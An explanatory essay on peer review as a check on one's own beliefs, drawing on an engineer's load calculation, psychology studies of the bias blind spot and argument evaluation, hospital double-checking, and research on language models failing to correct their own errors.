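# Peer Feedback as a Check on One's Own Beliefs, and When It Fails

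## What peer feedback is and why an agent needs it

Peer feedback is what one reasoner, the peer, tells another, the agent, about something the agent believes. It can be a verdict on whether the belief is right, a rival estimate, or reasons. A doctor gets it when a colleague reads the same scan, and an AI system gets it when a second model reviews its answer. The peer has roughly the same ability and information as the agent. Philosophers also have a stricter term, "epistemic peer", for someone whom the agent judged, before the two compared answers, to be as likely as the agent to get the question right. Chaturvedi and Kashyap (2026), in *Conciliation without Command*, take this definition from the philosopher Adam Elga. It concerns only accuracy, so epistemic peers can reason in quite different ways.

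Suppose an engineer has calculated the load that a beam must carry and is 80 percent confident that her figure is right. Her credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8. Before anyone orders steel, she gives the calculation to a colleague, who may object or approve. She could have rechecked it herself without taking up anyone else's time, so the first question is what the colleague can add.

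### What a second look can remove

Checking your own work does catch errors. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), the philosopher David Christensen describes two cases of splitting a restaurant bill. In the first, two friends work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The obvious explanation is that one of them slipped, since people often make mistakes in mental arithmetic without noticing. In the second, the diner who got $43 has worked out the sum on paper, checked it, and redone it on a calculator in several ways, getting the same answer every time. A slip by that diner is now a poor explanation, because it would have had to recur with every method.

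But if the bill already included service and the diner didn't know, they would get the same wrong answer, $43, in their head, on paper and with a calculator. Random errors vary between attempts and fall on either side of the truth, but this error is systematic. It pushes every attempt the same way because it comes from an assumption, a piece of information or a method that all the attempts share.

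Suppose the true load on the beam is 500 kilonewtons. The engineer has left out the cladding, which accounts for 40, and she also makes small errors in reading the dimensions. Three passes on different days give her 463, 458 and 459, which average 460. Her misreadings have cancelled out, but the cladding is still missing. The mean squared error of the three passes is about 1,604.7, of which 1,600 comes from the missing cladding and only 4.7 from scatter. Averaging more passes can remove at most the 4.7.

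Her colleague, working from the drawings, includes the cladding but allows 10 too much for the floor finish, and gets 510. Averaging 460 and 510 gives 485, which cuts her error from 40 to 15. The gap between the two estimates is probably more useful to her than the mean. Her own passes never differed by more than 5, so slips are unlikely to explain a difference of 50, and the two of them can look for something that one counted and the other left out.

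Guessing games give an idea of how error divides up among real people. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million entries to three competitions at Dutch casinos, in which visitors guessed the number of objects in a large container for a prize of €100,000. They write the error of person *i* on guess *j* (on a logarithmic scale) as

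$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the error common to everyone, $u_i$ is that person's own standing bias and $v_{ij}$ is random noise. Averaging many guesses by one person removes only the noise. Averaging across people removes the noise and the personal biases as well.

If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the personal biases have variance $\tau^2$, then averaging unlimited guesses from one person still leaves a variance of $\tau^2$, while averaging one guess from each of $T$ people leaves $(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/T$. The two are equal when $T = 1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In the casino data, the biases had about twice the variance of the noise, which makes $T$ about 1.5, so averaging in one other person's guess helped more than averaging any number of one's own. Neither kind of averaging reduces $\mu$, which can be large. In 2015 the container held 22,186 objects, but the geometric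 mean of all the guesses, the average best suited to such lopsided data, was 41,278.

Waiting before making a second guess helps somewhat. Averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent, while averaging guesses made more than five weeks apart reduced it by roughly 30 percent. However, the players chose when to guess again, and an earlier preregistered replication found no benefit from delay.

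Skill seems to make self-checking less useful. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Averaging an untrained person's repeated answers gave a better estimate. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, first guesses had about a fifth of the squared error, and the gain from averaging one's own answers disappeared, because trained people gave almost the same answer each time. Averaging across different people still helped. Estimating asterisks is very different from structural design, but an experienced engineer who gets 460 three times in a row may be in a similar position. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that language models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside.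 *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes that a model review its work in a fresh session.

In engineering itself, the evidence is limited. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989) attributes a large proportion of structural failures to human error at the design stage, and holds that adequate checking could have averted many of them. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulated the design of a concrete office frame and found that 78 percent of designs were free of error with no checking, 85 percent when designers checked themselves and 89 percent when a superior checked too. The superior's check matters more than the four-point gain suggests, because it removed nearly all the errors that left the beam badly short of reinforcement. For an experienced designer, the estimated probability that the frame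 would fail fell from 1.1 to 0.3 in a thousand. By its makers' account, the model's error rates are subjective and still need calibrating against real cases, so only the comparisons between its results mean much. The simulated checker also judges only whether a result looks realistic, so it would probably miss an error such as 460 kilonewtons in place of 500.

### Verdicts, estimates and reasons

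The colleague might hand the sheet back and say only "this is wrong". He might give an estimate of 510. Or he might tell the engineer that her sum leaves out the cladding shown in the drawings, a reason she can test for herself.

If her colleague gives only a verdict, she should rely on it only as far as she has grounds for trusting him. An estimate also depends on trust, but it lets her know that he thinks the figure is too low, and by how much. If he gives a reason, she can check it against the drawings. Her evidence then comes from the drawings, so it hardly matters whether he is reliable, or even friendly.

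The philosopher Alvin Goldman draws a related distinction in *Experts* (2001), which considers a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. A hearer has "direct" justification when he can see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. He has "indirect" justification when he can't see this but infers from how well one expert handles the other's objections that she probably knows more. Goldman thinks indirect justification is delicate, because a practised debater can seem better informed than she is. Laypeople often have to rely on it, but the engineer mostly doesn't, because she has the training to check a peer's reasons. This is a good argument for asking a peer for reasons whenever he can supply them. Sometimes an experienced peer has a sound sense that a figure is low but can't say why, and then he can give only a verdict.

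Dissent can also provide first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, as the drawings bear on the load, or higher-order evidence, which bears on how well someone has reasoned about the question. Christensen illustrates higher-order evidence with a drug trial in which a volunteer takes a pill and then solves an algebra problem. The pill may be a placebo, or it may impair his ability to do algebra without his noticing. He should trust his answer much less than usual, although the pill has nothing to do with the problem and a bystander solving the same problem could ignore it.

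A peer's disagreement is often both higher-order evidence and testimony. Chaturvedi and Kashyap describe a hard multiple-choice maths question with the options 23, 25, 28 and 29. The agent answers 28, then learns that an equally reliable peer answered 25. The disagreement is higher-order evidence that the agent has made a mistake, so its confidence in 28 should fall. The peer's answer is also testimony in favour of 25, which should now rank above 23 and 29, since neither of them chose those. With only the higher-order evidence, as in the drug trial, the agent would lose confidence in 28 but have no particular reason to move towards 25.

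The engineer could get either kind of evidence alone. If her colleague tells her that the client changed the cladding yesterday, he gives her new first-order evidence but no reason to think she reasoned badly from what she had. If he points out that she did the calculation at the end of a double shift, she has a reason to doubt her reasoning but learns nothing new about the load. His figure of 510 is both evidence about the load and a reason to doubt her reasoning.

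She cannot supply the higher-order part herself. As Christensen observes, a person who has worked out $43 gets no reason to become more or less confident from reflecting that she got $43. Learning that a reliable friend also got $43 should raise her confidence, and learning that the friend got $45 should lower it. She can use the friend's reaction to the evidence to check whether she read it correctly, but not her own reaction, since that is what is in doubt.

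### When feedback carries information

None of this works unless the colleague's response depends in some way on whether the calculation is right. The likelihood ratio makes the requirement exact. It is the number of times more probable a piece of feedback is if the belief is wrong than if it is right:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{belief wrong})}{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{belief right})}$$

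If the colleague objects three times as often to wrong calculations as to right ones, his objection has a ratio of 3 and should lower the engineer's confidence. His approval then has a ratio below 1 and should raise it. How much her confidence should change depends on both the ratio and the 0.8 she started with.

If the ratio is exactly 1, she should not change her confidence. A colleague who approves nine sheets in ten regardless of what is on them gives her no information, whether he approves or objects. Feedback is informative only if the probability of the peer's response depends on whether the belief is correct. Even a colleague who objected mainly to correct work would meet this condition, and anyone who knew his habit could learn from him.

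Goldman proves a version of this for experts who agree, using the inverted ratio, with the true case on top. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second then concurs. The second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to follow the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Whether the second expert follows 80 percent of the time or 40 doesn't matter. In the extreme case, a guru's disciple believes whatever the guru believes, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman sees two ways a second opinion can add some. The second person may reach it independently, as another eyewitness does, or may start from the first person's reasons and look for objections the first person never considered. The engineer's colleague could likewise recalculate from the drawings or check her sheet for omissions, but just glancing at the total and initialling it would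 do neither.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. Their dispute is about whether an opinion that depends on another always has a ratio of 1. It doesn't affect the point that an opinion with a ratio of 1 adds nothing.

A real review can fall short of the condition, as happened with a bridge in Miami. In March 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge fell onto the road below and killed six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, explained the causes in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019). The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on the joint that failed and overestimated its strength. According to a check after the collapse, the joint needed about 13 square inches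 of reinforcing steel in addition to the 4.8 in the design.

An outside firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the plans and certified them. Florida's manual required a reviewer to verify the design with "different programs and independent processes", and Louis Berger built its own computer model. But the model treated the finished bridge as a single structure and did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that his firm and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time for it. Louis Berger had cut its fee from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven. The certificate may have been decent evidence about the main members, but it was no evidence about the joint that failed, because Louis Berger would have signed it whether FIGG's figures for that joint were right or wrong.

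Even a peer with enough time may give a response that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. He may be biased, and decide on his response before doing the calculation because he leans toward one answer or has a stake in it. He may be competing with the agent, and gain by approving a belief he can see is wrong. Or he may share the agent's flaws. A colleague who learned from the same handbook to leave out the cladding will also get 460, and approve it in good faith.

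## Errors that others catch and the agent misses

The engineer who left out the cladding might well have noticed the same omission on someone else's sheet. If so, she has the knowledge to catch the error but doesn't apply it to her own work. Psychologists have measured similar gaps in how people judge bias and arguments, and computer scientists have found a similar one in language models. How much a peer can help her depends partly on how much of the gap she could close by herself.

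### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly each applied to themselves and to the average American. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

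Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so a second survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with their average classmate. They rated their own bias at 5.05 on average and their classmates' at 5.85. This gap is smaller than the first but harder to excuse, because accurate ratings would have given equal averages when the students compared themselves with their own class.

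The researchers also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought they had flattered themselves. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and 10 thought they had been too modest. By the researchers' count, at most 46 of the 79 could have been better than average.

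These samples were small, but Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in a larger, preregistered study, *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They repeated the surveys with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and found a gap of 1.00 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.33), compared with 0.86 in the original survey of classmates. They also described the better-than-average effect to 621 Americans who had just rated themselves, and only 18 percent acknowledged that they had rated themselves too favourably.

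People often notice biases in others that they miss in themselves. The usual explanation is that they judge themselves largely by introspection, looking at their own thoughts and intentions, but judge others by their behaviour. Someone who wonders whether she is biased searches her thoughts for a sign of it and finds none, because biases mostly work outside awareness. She can't search a colleague's thoughts, so she goes by what he does. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that doctors tend to think gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues but not themselves.

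If introspection were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear for failings that people can observe in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, and found no significant gap. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested many more people and found a gap of 0.34 standard deviations, clearly smaller than the gap for biases. So it is probable that introspection explains part of the blind spot and self-flattery explains some of the rest. The two are hard to separate because the biases people can't observe in themselves also tend to be the ones they would be ashamed of.

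An outsider who calls someone biased may be wrong. The gap between the bias people see in themselves and the bias they see in others could arise because they underrate their own, overrate everyone else's, or both. Pronin and colleagues call people "often overzealous detectors" of bias in their peers. An outsider may also call someone biased mainly because he disagrees with them.

Their last experiment shows how a charge of bias can be one-sided. Pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did, and the ratings in those pairs averaged 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7. Each student then rated how much the scores had influenced the two opinions. High scorers put the influence at 3.67 for themselves and 5.00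 for their partners, while low scorers saw little difference (3.40 and 3.60).

The high scorers were probably right that their partners rejected the test because of a bad score. But the scores were fake, so the partners were also right that the test was invalid. A person can reach a true belief for a self-serving reason, so pointing out the reason doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

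*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think someone else wrote it. The study used logic problems, which have right answers, whereas it is hard to establish how biased a person is.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five syllogisms, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers, and wrote a reason for each answer. They then went through the problems again, saw their earlier answer beside an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their answer.

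On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as another participant's. They told participants who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and those who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one.

Among the people who didn't notice that the argument was their own, 56 percent rejected it. They rejected it more often when their original answer was wrong (66 percent) than when it was right (41 percent). The share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent.

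The second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether people simply do better when they see a problem again. It added an earlier step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. After that, the researchers played the same trick.

Writing arguments for their answers didn't help participants catch their own errors. Those who later failed to notice that their own arguments were being presented as a stranger's changed 24 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones when they wrote the arguments. A few minutes later, when the same arguments seemed to come from a stranger, they rejected 69 percent of those for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones, or 58 percent overall.

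In both experiments, people rejected a disguised argument about 1.6 times as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so a rejection was modest evidence of an error. When they reviewed answers as their own, they changed wrong answers about 0.8 times as often as right ones. In a group of 86, that likelihood ratio is indistinguishable from 1, so a change was not detectable evidence of an error.

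The main limitation is that many people noticed the trick. When the researchers described it afterwards, 53 percent in the first experiment and 46 percent in the second said they had noticed it. Some were probably mistaken, since most couldn't say which problem had changed, but the researchers excluded them all to be cautious, leaving 108 people in the first experiment and 86 in the second. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice, so those who remained had more often been wrong and may have cared less about their answers.

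The trick made a person who had answered wrongly see her own argument as a stranger's, but it also showed her the right answer under her own name. If people had merely clung to whatever answer bore their name, they would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often, and they didn't. Still, the experiments can't separate the effect of the stranger's name from the effect of seeing the right answer. When the engineer rereads her sheet, she can pretend that a stranger wrote it, but she doesn't have the correct figure of 500 kilonewtons to compare with her 460.

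Trouche and colleagues think that agreeing with a conclusion makes people scrutinize the argument for it less, whoever wrote the argument. Earlier research had found that people are also less critical of a stranger's argument when they like its conclusion. People always agree with the arguments they produce for their own side, so those arguments get the least scrutiny.

The researchers connect this to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that reasoning works best in dialogue. Opening a conversation with a weak argument can be efficient, because the other person will point out its flaws and the speaker can then repair it. The results fit this theory but don't test it. If the theory is right, a person working alone lacks the criticism that reasoning depends on to work well.

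### The same gap in language models

A language model makes a cleaner comparison possible, because an experimenter can put exactly the same error in its own mouth or in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, does this with about 2,000 questions, from trivial sums to hard mathematics. In one condition, the user's message contains a wrong answer or a faulty solution. In the other, the same words stand at the start of the model's own reply, as if it had just written them, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

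$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0 percent means that a model recovers from its own errors as often as from the user's, and 100 percent means that it never recovers from its own. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, recovered from 99.7 percent of the user's errors and 42.7 percent of its own, a blind spot of 57 percent. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

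The models tested often fail to correct their own errors when they would correct the same errors from a user, but most of this blind spot disappears if the experimenter adds the word "Wait" after the error. On school-level mathematics problems, the models reached the right answer 88 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 18 percent when it was their own. Adding "Wait" raised the 18 percent to 80. Averaged over all the questions, it cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The models were evidently already able to fix most of these errors but didn't do so without the added word.

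Tsui traces the problem to training. In the example conversations commonly used to train ordinary models, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" to introduce a correction. Answers written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length first, contain dozens. Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 such answers, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, but the model improved on mathematics, so it probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with errors from elsewhere.

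Every question in this test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer. If a prompt leads a model to change right and wrong answers equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a change is no evidence that the original answer was wrong. *Cross-Context Review* cites earlier work in which models asked to correct themselves sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

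Planted errors may also be easier to fix than a model's natural ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4 to 11 percent. This is a lower bound on what they could have caught, and the problems were often hard for models of that size. But it suggests that changing the apparent author helps much less with errors that the model was already likely to make.

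In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix planted errors and found that the skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. Even when a model noticed its mistake, it often made the same one again.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical account of why a model finds the same error harder to correct in its own output than in text from another source. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, which may grow or fade as the model keeps writing. The spectral radius, $\rho$, is above 1 if the disturbance grows and below 1 if it fades, and they argue that a blind spot arises exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. In their measurements, text models with $\rho$ above 1 had blind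 spots of 61 to 70 percent, and those with $\rho$ below 1 had blind spots of 8 to 14 percent. However, the two groups were also trained differently, which could explain the differences in both $\rho$ and blind spots.

Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" is weaker. They derive that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. This threshold falls to zero at $\rho = 1$ and is negative beyond it, so, as they acknowledge, it is meaningless in the cases where their theory predicts a blind spot. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, but by their own theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

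Tsui's more direct evidence comes from how the model tracks who is speaking. He found that its internal activity differs depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. When he shifted one small model's activity towards the "user" pattern without changing any words, it recovered from 26 percent of its planted errors on the school-level problems, up from 2 percent. It recovered from 65 percent when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so the word must work in some other way.

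An explicit label saying who wrote a passage seems to matter much less than the passage's place in the conversation. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), telling a model that it had written an answer, instead of attributing the answer to another assistant, raised the model's rating of the answer's reliability by about 0.1 points on a 7-point scale and did not change how willing the model was to correct it. Tsui's results show that moving a wrong claim to a different place in the conversation has a larger effect. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise reports that changing the role attached to a claim affects whether models openly flag an error.

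Newer models may recover well from planted errors and still overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, a reasoning model, write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely each was to be correct. They then ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked. How well the ratings separated good fixes from bad can be measured by how often a randomly chosen good fix was rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

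When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a fresh conversation, where they were presented as material from a user, it ranked a bad fix above a good one in about 1 pair in 100. The error rate was about 8 in 100 when it rated each fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply.

Most of the drop came from higher ratings for fixes that failed. The layout of the conversation can't be the whole cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the same two layouts. A developer who tests a reviewing model only on other models' code would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own code.

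### What a change of standpoint leaves out

A peer helps partly by having distance from the work, and an agent can get some of that distance alone. The engineer can leave her sheet for a week and then read it as if a new colleague had handed it in. A model can review its answer in a fresh conversation. To check for bias, the engineer could look at her record as she would look at someone else's. If eight of her last ten estimates were too low, she can weigh that behaviour without searching her thoughts for a motive.

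In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model checks its own work on long tasks by making several attempts and investigating where they disagree. It checks one claim at a time, looking up a source again or redoing a calculation. Having a rival answer to consider gives the model some of what the people in Trouche's experiments got from the switch. But this works only if the attempts differ, and the engineer's three passes all left out the cladding. For requirements that every attempt has missed, the system relies partly on a list of checks that people wrote, so some of its advantage still comes from other people.

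An error of omission is especially hard to find alone because nothing looks wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those a model makes on doubt alone. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind and ordinary models almost never did, which may be one reason reasoning models have so little of Tsui's blind spot. The engineer's figures add up correctly to 460, so to find her error she would have to doubt a sum that looks fine.

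Noticing an error isn't enough if the agent lacks the knowledge to correct it, and viewing the work from another standpoint won't supply that knowledge. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined four fairly small open models and concluded that their main weakness was failing to notice errors as they wrote. Yet even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems.

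Agents may miss a larger share of their own errors as they get better. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The suggested reason is that a strong model has already avoided the shallow errors, so those that remain lie deeper in its reasoning. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, all now old, but it fits the finding that practised estimators gained nothing from averaging their own guesses.

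A fresh session alone may do little to help a model review its own work. In the data from *Cross-Context Review*, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent and reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent on F1, a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses those data and finds no significant difference. It also describes an experiment in which a second round of review by the same model made the results worse, with 62 percent more false alarms.

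A second model might help more with factual errors than with faults in code. Tracing the steps carefully often reveals a fault in code, and the model that wrote the code may be able to do this as well as any other. Rereading a false claim, however carefully, doesn't reveal the error, so a second model could help if it has the correct information.

The engineer's omission could be of either kind. If she knows that the beam carries the cladding and skipped that line, she may find the gap once she reads the sheet as if someone else had written it. But if she believes that the cladding hangs from a different beam, she would miss the same omission on anyone's sheet. She then needs a colleague who believes otherwise, or who at least asks her which beam the cladding hangs from.

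## How to ask for feedback that can reveal an error

After deciding to show her work to a colleague, the engineer still has to choose whom to ask, how much to show him, how to word the request and when to compare results. If she makes any of these choices badly, he may approve the sheet whether or not it includes the cladding.

### Whom to ask, and whether to answer first

The engineer needs someone who could spot the error and would tell her about it. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior nurse has prepared. If the engineer is senior and her colleague is new, his approval is therefore weak evidence that she is right, though an objection from him would be strong evidence that she is wrong.

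A good reputation can also weaken a check. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people are more likely to slacken on shared work when their partner performs well. In earlier experiments, people did not slacken with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people work harder. A colleague who admires the engineer may check her sheet less carefully, so in a large office the engineer might leave her name off it.

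An agent can also keep the two opinions independent by settling on an answer before hearing the peer's. If the engineer heard "510" before she started, she might make small choices that brought her to 510 as well, and the agreement would be little evidence that the answer is right. The drawback of answering first is that people tend to cling to an answer once they have one.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, measured how much accuracy people lose by clinging to their own estimates. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods, with a small bonus for each estimate within 15 percent of the truth. About half the students saw the name of each food, entered an estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. The rest saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six other people's estimates.

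The "blindfolded" students, who didn't know the food, did better. They missed by 66.0 calories on average, while the students who knew the food missed by 91.2 at first and by 76.2 after seeing the other estimates. Those who knew the food kept their first estimates 52.5 percent of the time. They had six opinions to use, including their own, but were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random, which missed by 74.1 calories. They were also more confident than the blindfolded students (56 percent compared with 47).

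Skipping the first estimate didn't help. In a second study, with 89 people, nobody had to enter one, and those who knew the food still missed by more (76.0, against 66.1 for those who didn't). They had probably formed a view as soon as they read the name. Learning the name later did help. In a third study, with 92 people, one group gave a blindfolded estimate, then learned the food and could revise. Their revised answers missed by 66.2, compared with 78.2 for people who had known the food from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44 to 60 percent but didn't make them more accurate.

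This doesn't mean an agent should generally avoid having a view. The students were no better informed than the people whose estimates they saw, and they saw five or six estimates at a time. With only one peer, an agent who has no view can do little but copy him. The engineer has also already read the drawings and can't forget them.

In the study, a plain average of the six opinions missed by only about 55 calories and was more accurate than both groups. When several comparable people give estimates, the agent can therefore write down her own and combine them using a rule she chose beforehand. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe a panel of physicians writing guidelines on gallbladder surgery, whose administrator had to keep his own opinion out of it and apply an averaging formula.

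People seem to cling to an answer because they think it is theirs, whatever their reasons for it. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) reused the switch from their experiments on arguments with estimates of life expectancy in eight countries. For one country, they presented an arbitrary figure as the person's own earlier answer and the person's real answer as a stranger's. In the first experiment, 76 of 99 people didn't notice. In all four experiments, people who missed the switch favoured the figure they believed was their own. If they had been going by the reasons behind their original answer, they should have preferred the "stranger's". Underweighting other people's opinions in this way is called egocentric discounting, and it is a good reason to let someone who hasn't made an estimate compare the two figures.

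### How much of the work to show

The engineer could give her colleague the drawings and ask what load the beam carries. She could also tell him that she got 460, or hand him the whole calculation.

If he sees only the question, her answer can't influence his, but the question can still lead him to repeat her mistake. If she asks him to add up the loads on her list, his total will omit the cladding too, so she should give him the drawings instead. If he sees her answer, he may stop checking once he gets a figure near 460. If he sees the whole calculation, he can find the line that is wrong, but he may also follow her reasoning and overlook the cladding as she did.

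Redoing a simple clerical task is clearly a better check than reading over the work. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues asked 412 students to find and correct errors deliberately placed in the entries from 20 data sheets. Some students retyped the data and compared the two versions, while others checked the existing entries by eye or read them aloud, alone or with a partner. Retyping was substantially more accurate, though slower.

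Hospitals have tried to get the same benefit by having a second nurse check medication. In an independent check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and patient without hearing what the other found. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect ("this is five milligrams of morphine, isn't it?"). Johanna Westbrook, who leads patient safety research at Macquarie University, reviews the evidence in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026).

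Her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in a hospital whose policy required independent checks for nearly 70 percent of them. Only 1 percent of the doses that required an independent check got one. About 93 percent got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without. These rates are high partly because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. The primed checks made no detectable difference. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether they work.

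Where the policy let nurses choose, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors than the rest (29 per 100, against 37). Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so a primed check may still work when someone wants it. But the nurses chose which doses to have checked, and those doses may have differed in other ways.

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks in a simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66 percent of the errors and pairs checking independently caught 78 percent. If each member of a pair had caught 66 percent and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89 percent:

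$$1 - (1 - 0.663)^2 \approx 0.89$$

The second nurse helped, but only about half as much as this simple model predicts. The whole benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63 percent of errors alone and 83 percent with an independent check. Less experienced nurses caught 73 percent alone and 67 percent with a check, a difference that could be chance.

Other evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. It concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checking is better than single checking. Westbrook goes further and wants hospitals to stop routinely requiring second checks. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped them for high-risk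 drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. Her case is strong against the usual practice but weaker against independent checks by experienced staff. Those checks worked in her own trial, although the nurses said they had no time for them on a busy ward.

An engineer has more time than staff on a ward, and a beam can wait a day, so she can use both methods. She gives her colleague the drawings first and shows him her calculation only after he has written down his own total. For a minor shelf bracket, a recalculation probably isn't worth an afternoon of his time.

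### Asking for a fault, and naming who must find it

"Does this look all right?" invites a yes. Suppose a colleague who only glances at a sheet objects to 30 percent of wrong calculations and 5 percent of right ones. The likelihood ratio of his approval, wrong to right, is then 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. This is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. If he recalculates, and objects to 80 percent of wrong calculations and still 5 percent of right ones, the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and his approval is much stronger evidence that the calculation is right.

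The engineer could ask him for the most serious fault he can find. This gives him permission to criticise, but he may then name a fault on every sheet, whether or not there is one, so she would learn nothing from the mere fact that he named one. She has to check the fault against the drawings, and he has to be free to answer that he found none. If he finds none, she should ask what he checked, since she learns more from "I recalculated the dead loads" than from "it seems fine".

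A specific request also works better than a general one. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, ten nurses used an old checklist and a new one to check infusion pumps that a colleague had set up. The new one had a step for comparing the patient's armband with the drug label, and with it the nurses caught 80 percent of the cases in which the drug was for another patient, up from 15 percent with the old one. It also had a stop sign with a reminder to consider whether the order made sense given everything they knew, but they caught none of the clinically wrong orders with either list. The engineer might therefore ask, "Which loads on the drawings are missing from my total?" She can't write a specific question about a fault she has never thought of, which is another reason to let him do the calculation from the start.

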